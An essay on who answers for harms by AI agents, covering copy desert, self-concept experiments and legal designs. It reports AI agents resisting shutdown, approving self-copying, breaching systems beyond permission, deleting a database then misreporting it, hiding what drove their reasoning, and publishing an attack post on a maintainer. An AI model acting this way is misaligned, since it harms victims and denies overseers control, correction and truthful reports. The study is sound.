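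Holding every copy fully responsible may seem excessive. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) considers a killer who divides into two people. If the killer deserved twenty years in prison, each resulting person seems to deserve twenty, since the other's existence should not shorten either sentence. A second division would produce four people and eighty years of deserved punishment for one murder. Pummer argues that people who believe wrongdoers deserve punishment must either accept such increases or give up the belief.

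*There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, a reply to Pummer, accepts that if a killer were copied a million times, each copy would deserve the full punishment, but insists that they would all deserve it for the same act. It argues that if the copies later merged into one person, that person would have one murder to answer for, whereas a person formed from a million separate murderers would have a million. Tracking the act is also useful for AI agents, since a swarm may split and merge several times during a task.

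An explanation is also easier to duplicate than a prison term. The bride can ask both copies why the helper cancelled her reservation and compare their answers without wronging anyone. But she lost only one hall, so she isn't entitled to be compensated twice just because there are two copies.

An unrelated instance of the same model is in a different position, since it did not cancel the reservation or inherit any record of doing so. Sebo (2015), in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, describes identical twins with the same dispositions who both drive home drunk. One runs over a child and the other arrives safely. Their family can't blame the second twin for the death, but can ask what they can infer about him from his twin's conduct. Similarly, the cancellation is evidence of what other instances with the same weights and similar instructions would do, which is a reason to correct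 them before they do it.

Sebo also argues that people can take on responsibility for things they did not do. A president may have to apologise for a predecessor's war, and someone who inherits drug money may have to give it up. Similarly, an agent that takes over the booking helper's work could have to explain the cancellation from the records, or release the hall, even though it did not make the cancellation.

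### Which copies does a model treat as itself?

What an agent is trying to preserve matters for deterrence. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas and colleagues study different boundaries an AI system could draw around itself. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character and the system with its surrounding tools and instructions. The experiments test whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour.

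In separate experiments for *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to describe themselves in one of five ways. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to and when it ends. The dialogues contained no preferences, so they didn't teach the models to protect themselves. Hao and Ho then gave each version hypothetical choices, including a proposal to shut the model down and give its work to a replacement, and collected 64 answers per scenario.

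| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The versions that identified with their weights usually accepted shutdown if an identical copy would continue, and usually refused if the replacement was unrelated. Those that identified with the running instance refused in both cases. So deleting an instance would threaten some of these models and hardly matter to others. Models that identified with something copyable also approved making an extra copy of themselves 42 to 53 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent before training, even though the copy had no practical use.

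These were answers to multiple-choice questions, and no model could copy itself or prevent a shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment closer to real behaviour, in which Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. Another possible explanation is that the warning made shutdown sound more serious.

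If training can move these boundaries, developers have some control over how many agents a sanction would have to reach. The boundaries also matter for Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its retired models, which it made partly to reduce the models' resistance to shutdown. As Arbel and colleagues point out, that promise won't reassure an agent whose goals depend on a particular conversation or set of memories. The versions in Hao and Ho's experiments that identified with the running instance are an example.

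### If only humans answer

A sceptic could say that it doesn't matter which entity acts, because an AI agent can't pay damages or go to prison and some human will have to answer. Arbel and colleagues attribute a similar view to the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who says the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among humans when robots and AI systems cause harm. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, sees little to gain from pretending that today's robots have intentions.

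Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company should be held responsible if a manager ordered the killings or ignored clear warnings, but it can't foresee every employee's private plans or watch everyone all day. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the murders by not committing them. AI agents also make decisions that no human reviews, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of using them. So Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to sanction the agents themselves, through an "algorithmic corporation" that would own assets and could be sued.

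The comparison between an AI agent and a Wal-Mart employee is weakened by how much more control people have over the agent. A developer can change a model's weights and an operator can withdraw its permissions, but Wal-Mart can't retrain an employee's character or make it physically impossible for the employee to commit murder. The employee also knows about prison and wants to avoid it. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents adapt to costs because they pursue goals, and they built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. That makes deterrence possible, but a human who can prevent the harm by changing the system may still be the better target.

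Even if only humans can answer for what AI agents do, someone has to work out which agent did what. Build 3847.20b seems to have received instructions from both your Alexa and MeshBoost. If it was working for MeshBoost, the FBI should ask that company why its agent authorised the route. If it was one of your eighteen Claudes, investigators will want to know what you allowed when you tapped "Yes", and what Anthropic trained Claude to do with that permission.

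## Can an AI agent be the one who answers?

Suppose the FBI establishes that build 3847.20b was one of your eighteen Claudes, and that it is still running and has kept its records. An investigator could ask it why it authorised that route and get a fluent reply within seconds. Whether that reply would count as answering for the route depends on what an addressee must be able to do.

A courier who has scraped a car can understand the owner's complaint and give his own reasons. The owner's response can change him, so that he checks his mirror next time. He also has something to lose, such as his job. People usually have all three of these features, but one can be present without another. A dying courier can still explain himself although no penalty will matter to him, and a company can lose money over a decision that none of its present staff understands. Darwall's conditions are about understanding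 a demand, whereas Bovens's definition mentions consequences, which matter only to someone with something to lose.

### Reasons of its own

An agent can give its own reasons only if it has some. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within pre-programmed objectives and do not truly pursue goals. If so, the booking helper had no reason of its own for cancelling the wedding reservation, and was a means for the customer to get the hall they wanted.

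Arbel and colleagues disagree. In their view, an agent's goals come from its training data, the rewards it received in training, its operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, so no human fully knows or shares them. An agent planning a poetry reading has to decide where to hold it, whom to invite and how to handle clashing schedules. If no human made these decisions, they argue, the simplest description is that the agent made them.

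The cancellation fits this description, since nobody told the helper to cancel anything. But Arbel and colleagues use words like "want" only to describe behaviour, and they point out that even bacteria change course towards nutrients. Goals in this sense help predict what an agent will do. To answer the bride, the helper would also have to understand why she might object.

An AI agent may not need to be conscious to answer for its actions. According to a summary by the research group MINT Lab, Jen Semler's article on moral agency argues that something without consciousness could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. The argument is about what is possible, so it doesn't establish whether any current agent meets all four conditions.

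An agent that has reasons may still misreport them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. In many of the tests, models that had used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning less than a fifth of the time. An agent can also be wrong about what it has done. Arbel and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025, although it had been told to change nothing, and then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable.

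Other experiments are more encouraging. Arbel and colleagues cite work by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to choose one flat, loan or holiday over another using an arbitrary weight for each feature. The models could then describe those weights fairly accurately. Some models seem to have some access to what drives their choices, but an investigator couldn't assume this in a particular case.

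People misreport their motives too, and courts check what they say against other evidence. With an AI agent, investigators could go further and restart a copy of the booking helper from its saved records, delete the instruction that stressed securing the date, and see whether it still cancels. This might reveal the cause better than any explanation from the helper. But the investigators would be taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude, because they would be studying how the helper works without needing it to answer them.

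### Consequences that change nothing

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, a vehicle and then a bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, while Uber faced no criminal liability.

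Hu and Rong's *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability* uses this case to introduce "consequence reception". A system has this property if a sanction durably changes whatever produces its future behaviour. Vasquez got a criminal record, but the sanction did not reach the software that had misclassified Herzberg.

Hu and Rong call the signal that produces such a change "pain", whether or not anyone feels it. They compare AI agents to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes, who could explain the risks in an experimental gambling game but kept making harmful choices. An agent might likewise describe a penalty correctly without changing its behaviour.

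They set four conditions for receiving consequences and argue that current agents fail them all.

| Condition | How a person meets it | Why current agents fail, according to Hu and Rong |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary around whoever bears the consequence | A body | Users can get past an agent's safety training and draw out different behaviour |
| A lasting place where consequences build up | Memory | Operators can clear, edit, move or copy an agent's memory |
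| A way to turn experience into lasting change | Learning | An agent's weights stay fixed while it is in use |
| Future behaviour that depends on that change | Caution next time | A report of punishment affects an agent only while the text is in its context |

Some of these failures seem less fundamental than Hu and Rong suggest. As evidence against a boundary, they cite attacks that defeated the safety training of leading models every time. But someone fraudsters can always fool is still a distinct person. The fixed weights are a better argument, although an agent can also keep notes. If the events company saves a note telling its helpers never to cancel a stranger's reservation, every helper that reads it may behave differently for years. Someone can delete the note, as Hu and Rong would point out, but that is a problem of who controls the agent's memory, and a rule requiring the company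 to keep the note might solve it.

Hu and Rong also borrow their standard for accountability from Bovens but make it stricter. They read him as requiring consequences that durably constrain what the actor does later, whereas he requires only that the actor may face consequences. A court holds a driver to account each time it fines him for speeding, even if he never slows down. Hu and Rong could reply that the driver can learn from a fine and chooses not to. Watson draws a similar distinction between people who refuse to respond to blame and people who can't.

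If the agent can't receive consequences, the obvious alternative is the person or company behind it. A company meets all four conditions, but Hu and Rong object that it did not make the decision and often cannot intervene as fast as its agent acts. They borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a failure in machinery they could not meaningfully control. On their account, then, neither the agent nor the person or company behind it both makes the decision and receives the consequences.

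This is a fair worry about a safety driver with a few seconds to react, but it is less convincing for the events company, which chose the helper's permissions and can withdraw them. The company can learn from the bride's complaint without supervising every click, just as an employer can learn from a scraped car without watching every delivery.

For now, Hu and Rong would allow high-stakes agents only under a human principal who can intervene as fast as the agent acts, whose liability matches that degree of control, and who can always shut the agent down. Matching liability to control would by itself reward a company for giving up control. Their rule avoids this by forbidding the company to deploy an agent that acts faster than its principal can intervene. This would exclude many of the agents people find most useful, because they work faster than anyone can follow.

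Developers might eventually build agents that do receive consequences. Hu and Rong cite 2026 research that found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations affect how often the model attempts blackmail or cheats on a task. Hu and Rong suggest connecting such representations to outside sanctions and letting the model keep learning while in use. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably, and they acknowledge that doing so might create a system that suffers.

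### Nothing left to take

A fine could not have deterred the booking helper, which had shut down before anyone complained. But while it was running, it may have had the chance to finish its task to lose. Hu and Rong cite later shutdown tests, similar to the one on o3, that included more than 100,000 trials. Several of the thirteen models resisted shutdown in order to finish a task, one of them up to 97 per cent of the time, even with an explicit instruction to allow it. This doesn't show that the models fear shutdown, but a threat to interrupt their work might influence them. Such a threat could not have influenced the helper after it reported success, because its task was over.

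Even a long-running agent may be able to avoid a penalty. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues observe in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that people can't easily escape a bad record because their bodies and relationships are hard to change. A sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", set up to continue a business without its old debts. For sanctions to work on agents, institutions would have to make a fresh start difficult.

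### Agents that expect questions

Much of accountability is explaining actions and putting things right, so an agent might take part even if nobody can punish it. Cranefield and Oren set out a research agenda for agents that can give accounts and demand them from others. It covers what such agents have to do before, during and after a task.

Before it starts, the agent should plan for the possibility of later questions, for example by choosing a method that other people recognise as good practice. While it works, it should keep a "trace" of the situation at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and the result. A complete trace would overwhelm most people, so the agent needs to begin its answer with a summary and add detail as the questions require. People may also ask what it would have done in other circumstances.

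The booking helper's trace might show that it saw the provisional reservation, considered two other halls and cancelled because its instructions prioritized the date. The bride could ask whether it would have cancelled if the entry had said "wedding". The agenda also allows agents to ask the questions. If the hall had its own agent, that agent could have demanded a justification before accepting the cancellation.

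In Cranefield and Oren's fictional earthquake, a mapping drone crashes when its battery runs down in cold weather. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the drone's pre-flight check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator then sends all the drones better battery data and requires them to use it. Nobody punishes the drone, which has nothing to lose, but the inquiry makes a lasting change to how the drones behave. It hardly matters to the people waiting for the next drone that the operator made this change and the drone did not learn from a sanction, though Hu and Rong might object on those grounds.

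Cranefield and Oren distinguish several remedies, including correcting the error, paying compensation, punishing whoever was responsible and preventing a repetition. An agent with the right permissions could correct the error by releasing the hall, and its operator could prevent a repetition by changing the agent's rules, so only compensation and punishment clearly require someone with something to lose.

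All of this is still a proposal. Cranefield and Oren suggest a testbed that would check, among other things, whether an agent's account soundly explains what it did. That check faces the same difficulty as the hidden hints, because an agent that writes its own trace can leave out what influenced it. They also warn that inquiries tend to add layers of bureaucracy. If every helper has to justify every click, using the agents could take the operator longer than booking the hall by telephone.

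### Complaining without being blameworthy

The address theories mostly concern who can receive blame, but people also take part in morality by making demands, as Behdadi (2021) points out in *The Moral Addressor Account of Moral Agency*. A small child can protest that you broke a promise, even if you would not blame the child for breaking one. On Behdadi's view, we can have reason to treat someone as a moral addressor, a source of moral claims, whether or not they are a suitable addressee. Strawson's objective attitude is therefore too crude if exempting a child from blame also means no longer treating the child's complaints as moral claims.

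In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi argues that we should see every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests matter in their own right, as a potential source of claims. Someone who regards a patient only as an object of concern is likely to miss things that matter morally. This argument applies to an AI agent only if it is a moral patient. Behdadi's thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, discusses AI more directly and treats moral agency as the competence to take part in practices of responsibility. Behdadi concludes that attributing moral agency to AI systems is more plausible than philosophers usually assume, but recommends considering what would follow from attributing it before doing so.

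The hall's agent could complain to the events company on the bride's behalf, but it would probably be passing on her demand, as a solicitor's letter does. Even if some agents can make moral claims of their own, that would make them complainants like her, and she would still need someone to answer her complaint.

### Arresting the ship

So far, whether an agent could be an addressee has depended on its capacities. Another view is that institutions confer this status, whatever the thing itself is like, as they do with companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List tentatively defends the idea that AI systems, like corporate bodies, could sometimes bear responsibility themselves.

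The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner makes a broader argument in *Rights of Non-humans?* (2006), which begins with a church court in Autun, France, that tried some rats in 1522 for destroying barley. Teubner thinks treating non-humans as persons is a way of coping with uncertainty about them. When people can't explain or predict what something will do, they may deal with it as a partner that makes choices and responds to theirs. He sees no compelling reason to attribute actions only to humans and organisations. A non-human could also have this status in some areas of life but not others, so an electronic agent might count as an actor in contract law without having political rights.

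Admiralty law provides a more practical precedent. As Leibo and colleagues recount, a court can arrest a ship and let claimants sue the ship itself. This is useful because ships can do enormous damage, while their owners may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. If the owners don't come to court and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay it. This works without anyone believing that the ship is conscious or expecting it to explain the damage.

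Leibo and colleagues use this precedent to argue that personhood is an "addressable bundle of obligations". They call an entity addressable if others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. The bundle contains rights and duties, which a society can separate to suit its needs. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognise its place in Māori life and establish duties towards it. An AI agent might instead need duties of its own, so that a court could sanction it without anyone having to give it a vote or decide whether it is conscious.

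Their main case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They consider requiring every agent to have an owner, who would treat it as property, or a guardian, who would manage its affairs as a board manages a company. Either could provide an address for legal claims, but owners and guardians can die or hide, and an owner who is present may say that the agent's decision was unforeseeable. So they propose that the law sometimes treat the agent itself as the defendant. A court could seize its money, "arrest" its software or revoke the registration that allows it to trade.

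They describe two ways to stop such an agent from starting again under another name. One would give each agent a permanent identity, perhaps with a deposit that it forfeits for bad behaviour. The other would define agents by their relationships, so that an agent could not trade unless a supervisor and an organisation accepted it. If the agent caused harm, its supervisor might also face extra monitoring. This gives others a reason to watch the agent, but it may penalise some who could not have prevented the harm.

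The comparison with ships is weakest for ownerless agents, the case Leibo and colleagues care most about. Arresting a ship often works because the owner wants it back, so the court gets a person or a company to talk to. Arresting an ownerless agent stops it and may produce some money, but there is no owner to come forward. The victim has a defendant, but no one to answer for the harm unless the agent can give a reliable account of what it did.

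### A company run by AI agents

The "algorithmic corporation" of Arbel and colleagues keeps a human owner in the picture and lets AI agents manage the business. They present it as a legal design, which no country has yet adopted. It would work as follows:

1. A human sets up the corporation and discloses that he or she owns it. The corporation can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.
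2. The corporation has a digital certificate, which its agents use with a secret key. The owner gives the key to an AI manager. Anything an agent does with the certificate counts as the corporation's act, and anything done without it does not.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One might be able to spend up to $100, while another can only inspect settings.
4. The corporation owns the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals. If it harms someone, a court can take these assets.
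5. The manager therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to monitor the rest.
6. Corporations that choose badly waste their assets and eventually cannot pay for the computing power to run. The survivors tend to be those whose agents work towards consistent goals.

Suppose one Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent hands over the key to the corporation's money, the Copenhagen agent may spend it on a flight to Copenhagen, and the law will treat the purchase as valid. A careful manager might first let the Copenhagen agent only compare taxi prices. Arbel and colleagues expect these choices to group agents by their goals, so the law would not have to decide how many agents there are. The corporation would provide thin identity through its owner and thick identity through the goals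 its agents pursue together.

If the booking helper had belonged to such a corporation, the bride could have sued the corporation long after the helper shut down. The corporation could not have escaped liability by arguing that the helper had exceeded its role, because the law would not recognise the helper as a separate actor. But the hall's website let any visitor cancel a reservation, so the helper could have cancelled without showing a certificate. Arbel and colleagues recognise this problem and want the law to require businesses to check the credentials of the agents they deal with.

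A chain of digital signatures would also show who authorised the cancellation, but not why. To explain the cancellation, the corporation would need something like the trace that Cranefield and Oren describe.

### Can the owner walk away?

An owner of an algorithmic corporation would normally risk only what they had invested in it. Suppose its agent causes $50,000 of damage and the corporation has $10,000. The victim could collect $10,000 and would bear the other $40,000, even if the owner is rich. Critics could reasonably say that this lets humans escape liability, as Air Canada hoped to do by calling its chatbot a separate legal entity.

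Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable if those owners underfund a company, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud. An owner who directly ordered the harm, or a developer who negligently built the agent, would also be liable. They argue that making the owner pay for harm no human could reasonably have prevented would not deter anyone and might be unfair. Limited liability would also encourage people to use registered corporations instead of anonymous agents. They are willing to reconsider limited liability if experience shows that owners should bear more of the cost.

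The point about deterrence overlooks that the owner can choose whether to use an agent for a risky job at all, even if she can't prevent a particular mistake. If she had to pay the full $50,000, she might hire a person instead. Leibo and colleagues offer a partial solution based on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. They suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. This would keep the cap but make the victim less likely to find the fund empty.

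Hu and Rong object instead that the corporation has an address, but the AI agents inside it don't receive the consequences. A fine takes the corporation's money but doesn't change its agents' weights, and selection removes badly run corporations without teaching the surviving agents anything. An agent may also care only about achieving its goal, and so might abandon the corporation whenever that serves the goal better.

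Arbel and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. To be deterred, an agent only has to foresee that a fine would get in the way of its goal, even if it can't learn from its own punishment. A model with fixed weights can foresee this if someone tells it the law and the likely penalty. But the fine has to affect something the agent is set up to achieve. The booking helper would finish its task and shut down weeks before any court took the corporation's money. The incentive would have to reach a long-lived manager, which could then forbid its helpers to cancel other people's reservations. If the manager was set up only to book one Saturday, it would have no more reason for caution than the helper.

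Selection can't fully make up for this, because it works only after the harm has happened. It also favours corporations that keep their money, including any that harm people without getting caught.

The owner can weaken the incentive too. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI managers pursue goals the owner doesn't share, she might pay herself all the corporation's assets as dividends and close it. They think she might prefer to let productive agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But if she regularly withdraws the profits, her agents have less to lose from a lawsuit and the victim has less to collect.

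## What has happened when no one could be found behind an AI agent?

No country has created algorithmic corporations, so people harmed by AI agents in 2026 had to look for a person or company behind the agent. Some found no one for days or months. In the best-documented cases, someone was behind the agent the whole time but could not always explain what it had done.

### A rejected contribution

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and who review changes that outsiders propose. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The account was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on 12 February. Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an AI agent and turned the change down.

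Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions so that its reviewers aren't overwhelmed. He had also written up this task for beginners to learn from, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine, so they would have rejected it even if a human had submitted it.

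The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. It then linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code. Some of the post's claims were false, but about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog and not to his own account of what happened.

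The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh cites this as an example of accountability working, because more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be unhappy with and why. They could not see who was behind the agent that carried out the original attack.

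### Six days with only the agent in view

Anyone could write to MJ Rathbun on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and it often replied. It published an apology, but it also posted a comment disputing that its operator was responsible, because an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. An operator can also switch the agent off, which the comment did not mention. The comment described the agent both as having an operator and as having deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on.

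At this stage, Shambaugh did not know who had set up the agent or whether that person had ordered the attack post. With help from a reader, he plotted the account's activity and found that it had been active for 59 hours without a break, publishing the post eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not show who had started the software.

Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an agent on OpenClaw, the open-source software behind MJ Rathbun, to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could stay anonymous and prove the claim by sending him a unique key, then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have shown that the person writing to him controlled MJ Rathbun, which was all he needed to ask questions.

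### The operator's message

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a message that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and did not know why the agent had written it. After the complaints began, the operator told it to "act more professional".

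The message also included the agent's "soul" document, a file of plain-English instructions that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh considered several explanations and put rough odds on them. Each leaves someone with something different to answer for.

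| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | What there is to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the attack without instructions or approval | 75% | The operator's set-up and lack of supervision |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The attack itself |
| A human wrote it and pretended to be an agent | 5% | The attack and the pretence |

He thinks the exact cause of the attack matters little to the wider public, because either way personal attacks now take little effort and are hard to trace. It matters more for what he can demand, since someone who ordered the attack owes him an explanation for choosing him, but an operator who learned of it afterwards can only explain why they let an agent publish without restrictions.

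The attack comes closest to having no author if the agent itself added the lines that led to it, because then perhaps nobody chose to attack Shambaugh. But somebody chose software that rewrites its own instructions, told it not to ask before replying, and kept it running for six days after the post. The message contained no explanation for the delay.

People could now question the operator, but without a name, nobody could compel a fuller answer or bring a lawsuit. Shambaugh had found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped posting on GitHub. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

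### Four months without a culprit

RubyGems is a public registry of code for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May 2026, new accounts began flooding it with junk packages, and it stopped accepting new users for four days. The accounts had uploaded more than 2,000 packages, and another 88 appeared after registration reopened. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) quotes a board member of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, who called this a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio* reports that the people dealing with it assumed humans were responsible.

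In September, the non-profit research group Nightingale Collective traced the packages to agents belonging to OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* describes the evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. The agents had also accessed 49 of the same files as a group of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the wiki agents were its own.

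Anyone could have typed "oai" to cast suspicion on OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the resemblance to the wiki case more convincing evidence of the company's involvement. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for what it called benign tasks.

Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible for the attack. As Willison points out, either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after similar incidents had come to light, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. If OpenAI could not find it, even the company whose agents carried out the attack had failed to trace it. If OpenAI knew, only the victims were unable to trace the attack, and the company is also accountable for not telling them.

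When the company's link to the agents became public, nobody could yet convincingly explain why agents that were supposed to collect public information had flooded a code registry.

### A victim that did not know

Unlike RubyGems, which knew that something had happened, the Australian government learned only from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. After the portal refused it some information, the agent gained access to non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

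Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal. (It was still 18 June in the United States.)
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering billions of past test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
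- **11 September:** The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal has a security flaw.
- **Nine days after the email:** The prime minister's office learns of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox.

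It was as if the car's owner had never noticed the scratch, and the driver had found it two months later by checking old footage. People can't use a right to demand an answer if they don't know there is anything to ask about, so accountability depended on the company coming forward. Once it had, the government could easily reach it. Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a taskforce began considering whether anyone had committed a crime.

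### Who was looking

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI investigated and announced that its models were responsible. According to Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until Hugging Face told it weeks later.

| Target | Who noticed first | Who made the link to OpenAI | How long it took |
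|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | The registry | Outside researchers | Four months |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI, after hearing from Hugging Face | Weeks |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | Almost two months to find, and another month to report |

Better records might have shortened some of these delays, but a company can also know about an incident and not report it. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident. It acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI has since begun publishing regular reports. Forlini (2026)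 writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the October reports included two incidents that OpenAI classed as critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months later.

These cases don't show that someone can always be found, because a list of incidents traced to OpenAI leaves out any that nobody has traced. RubyGems might still be blaming human spammers if nobody had recognised the link with the German wiki.

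### Nothing to attach to

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that accountability sometimes fails because nobody is available who could fill the role of answering, not just because the right person is hard to find. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability" and trace it to the way people, institutions and software are arranged. They compare the role to that of a company director, which expertise alone can't give someone because the position exists only under rules that create it and determine who can hold it. If nobody in an arrangement could hold the position of answering for an AI system, a demand for accountability can't be directed at anyone.

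To find out when this happens, they analysed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, seven had legal backgrounds and seven studied AI's place in society. They identified 20 conditions. For example, responsibility is spread across a supply chain, software cannot be punished, and there is commercial pressure to put speed first. The conditions can reinforce one another. Dividing work among several companies, for instance, makes a harm harder to trace and gives each company someone else to blame.

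Nguyen and colleagues then turned each of the 20 conditions into a question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account. They found that 17 of the conditions were present. For example, OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, many parties supply its parts, and the attack on Shambaugh appeared too quickly for anyone to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues also note that earlier writers had usually assumed that people know who operates an AI system and can tell that it is artificial. In Shambaugh's case, the agent was the only visible actor, and it had a human-sounding name and a personal blog.

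Some of the conditions behind the score of 17 out of 20 could change, so the score doesn't mean that accountability is nearly impossible. One condition is that practitioners don't know the professional standards that apply to them, which training could fix. Another is that companies put profit before accountability, which a large enough fine might change. Reform is less likely to change AI agents' inability to understand or suffer punishment, but that rules out only the agent itself as the one who answers. Someone else could still be held responsible, just as you sue the owner if a dog bites you, as one interviewee observed.

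Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. They claim only that no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays as it is, which is much less striking. Nobody can identify the driver in a car park with no cameras, witnesses or other traces, but the owner can install a camera.

In the matplotlib case, the operator sent a partial explanation without any change to the licence, the software or the anonymous accounts. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that a voluntary message from someone nobody can question further or penalise is not accountability, and by Bovens's definition they would have a point. But from the day the agent published its post, there was a person to whom the demand for an explanation applied, even though nobody had a way to enforce it.

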